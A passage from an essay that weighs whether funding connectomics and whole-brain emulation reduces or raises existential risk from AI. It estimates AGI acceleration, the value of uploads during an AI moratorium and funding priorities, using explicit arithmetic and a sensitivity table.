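The essay is most tentative about connectomics, and cites Steven Byrnes's argument that mapping brains is good for AI safety. A commenter defends this view. The commenter thinks that most of human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex, which neuroscientists have already described in tens of thousands of papers, so a whole-brain map would add little to what they know about it.

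Innate drives, such as those behind compassion and loneliness, depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Researchers carefully characterise only about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first, and understanding the groups might help people design AI with humane motives.

The disagreement depends partly on timing. The defender hopes for a bare-bones human connectome in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short. The defender also thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive within 20 years, so the map might come too late. The essay's author expects AGI later but is more worried about losing time. Using deliberately rough numbers, the author would not shorten a 30-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving the alignment problem.

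### Whether $100 million would speed up AI by only a day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts a number on the spillover and finds it negligible. Of 20 major innovations in machine learning that it lists, only two drew strongly on neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks of 1989. Another five had a weak connection and 13 had none. From this and from spending figures, the essay estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress. It also estimates that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The acceleration is then

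0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days = 0.77 days

with a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

The spending figure hardly affects the conclusion. If relevant neuroscience gets only $0.5 billion a year, $100 million is 20% of it and the answer is 2.2 days.

A more important weakness is that the calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience. The net-harm essay claims that emulation research is unusually dangerous because it aims to reproduce what brains do, whereas most neuroscience doesn't. Suppose a $100 million project had a 1% chance of finding something that brought AGI forward by five years. The expected acceleration would be 18 days, more than 20 times the calculation's estimate.

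Past demand for such findings may also be a poor guide to future demand. For most of the period the list covers, nobody had $500 million to spend on looking for the brain's algorithms. Flourish now does, and according to the net-harm essay, another group, Astera Neuro, has similar plans and funding.

A list of famous innovations also misses tools. Google built TensorStore, a software library for handling enormous datasets, for its work on connectomes. Machine learning researchers now use it widely, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. It probably didn't bring AGI much closer, but it shows that even research that only maps brains can help AI developers.

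A few days to a few weeks therefore seems a fairer estimate than one day. Whether that is negligible depends on how large the benefit is.

### What the money would buy

The same essay estimates the benefit of funding. It assumes uploads can make a difference only if governments impose a moratorium on AI development around the time AGI arrives, so money spent before then helps only if it makes uploads ready before the moratorium collapses.

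The essay estimates that if AGI is five to ten years away, all emulation research done before it arrives would save one to two months afterwards, because AGI would redo most of the work anyway. An extra $100 million would be 15% to 30% of that research, so it would save about 0.3 months.

The next step is to estimate how much 0.3 months would matter. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, and uploads take *T* months to build. The chance that it lasts long enough is e^(−hT). Finishing *d* months sooner raises that chance by about

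d × h × e^(−hT)

which is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning that the moratorium lasts on average as long as the uploads take to build. With *T* = 12 months, the most that 0.3 months can add is

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) = 0.9%

The timing is unlikely to be so convenient, so the essay uses 0.3%. It then assumes a 1% chance that the world agrees on a moratorium *and* that uploads would be useful. In that case, having them in time would lower existential risk by ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

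0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

That benefit from spending $100 million works out at 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. But spending a full billion would buy only 0.05 basis points, because additional money saves less time. The first $10 million would buy 0.015 basis points, a rate of 1.5 per billion. According to the essay, $10 million might be worth spending and $1 billion clearly wouldn't be. A rate of 1.5 basis points per billion is therefore a reasonable threshold for judging other assumptions.

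| Input changed | From | To | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.3 |
| Months saved | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Added chance that uploads come in time | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| Time needed to build uploads | 12 months | 36 months | 0.1 |
| Chance of a world where this matters | 1% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Risk that uploads remove in that world | 10 points | 50 points | 1.5 |
| Amount spent | $100 million | $10 million | 1.5 |
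| Harm from bringing AGI forward a year | None | 1 point | −1.8 |

To save 1.5 months, $100 million would have to achieve about as much as the essay forecasts for the whole field. Uploads could remove 50 percentage points of risk only if the risk without them were at least 50%. The chance of a suitable world is the easiest input to dispute because nobody has a good way to estimate it. Someone who expects governments to take AI risk seriously could reasonably put it at 5%.

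Smaller changes to several assumptions also multiply together. If the chance of a suitable world is 3% and the moratorium is as well timed as possible, the result is about 2.8 basis points per billion, nine times the original estimate. The estimate is therefore too sensitive to its assumptions to show that emulation research is a bad investment, but it does show that the case for a large investment requires several favourable assumptions at once.

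The research is harmful only in the last row of the table, which uses the essay's figure for the acceleration. Suppose AGI carries a 20% existential risk and ten more years of preparation would halve it. Each year of preparation would then reduce the risk by about one percentage point, or 100 basis points. Bringing AGI forward by 0.77 days adds 0.21 basis points of risk, seven times the 0.03 basis points that the research removes.

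The harm outweighs the benefit if an extra year before AGI lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI believe a year would lower it by more than that. The essay is right that a day is very little, but by its own numbers the benefit is even smaller. For a $10 million project, the break-even point is about 0.7 percentage points per year, so even small projects need care if their results could help AI developers.

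### Other reasons to pay for it

Most people who fund brain mapping do so for reasons other than AI safety. Zanichelli and colleagues list scientific insight and faster testing of treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders among the motives for emulation. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* expresses hope that such maps will help people learn how to repair damaged neural pathways.

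Two projects from late 2026 show how wide the interest is. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, wants to use the same technology across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

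These motives can justify the research to someone who cares about medicine or science, since a better treatment for epilepsy is worth having whatever happens with AI. But they give a donor who cares mainly about AI risk less reason to fund it, because others may pay for the same maps anyway. The spillover to AI is just as large when a medical charity pays for the research.

People who want to preserve brains have a different motive. One commenter on the net-harm essay is interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive people after structural preservation, but expects this to happen only after the most dangerous period of AI development, if at all. Getting emulation ten years sooner does little for someone whose brain is well preserved and reliably stored, and may harm them if it makes an AI catastrophe more likely. Better preservation and storage would help them more than faster emulation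 would, and would be much less useful to AI developers.

Small projects may be worth funding even for sceptics. One group at the Foresight workshop wanted $5,000 to $50,000 to compare ways of scanning brains, and another wanted about $50,000 to look for the simplest organism whose memories someone could upload. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that around $100,000 could pay for benchmarks that measure how good a brain model is. The results could keep a much larger project from wasting money and help the public recognise a premature claim of success.

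### Where the next researcher or dollar should go

Zanichelli and colleagues would start with animals that have fewer than a million neurons. They estimate that emulating such an animal would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and they want that to succeed before anyone commits $1 billion or more to emulating a mouse. For large, coordinated efforts, they think start-ups and "focused research organisations" (teams set up to build a particular tool or dataset) may be better suited than academic laboratories, though they consider the laboratories' contributions vital.

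The net-harm essay recommends no funding for projects that aim at human emulation. It favours treaties and strong social norms against AGI research instead, along with neuroscience that might show how to make living people more intelligent. The defender of connectomics would fund both brain mapping and laboratory studies of the neurons behind human drives.

80,000 Hours would direct a researcher to governance, or to the question of whether anyone should work on emulation at all. It knew of nobody studying that question full time. It adds that the researcher might do more good working on one of its top priorities. The 2026 essay's author might spend $10 million on emulation before AGI, but not $1 billion.

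For a donor whose only aim is to reduce AI risk, governance work has an advantage over all the laboratory work, because rules on copying, consent and testing would be useful if uploads came early, and drafting them would not help AI developers build AGI sooner.
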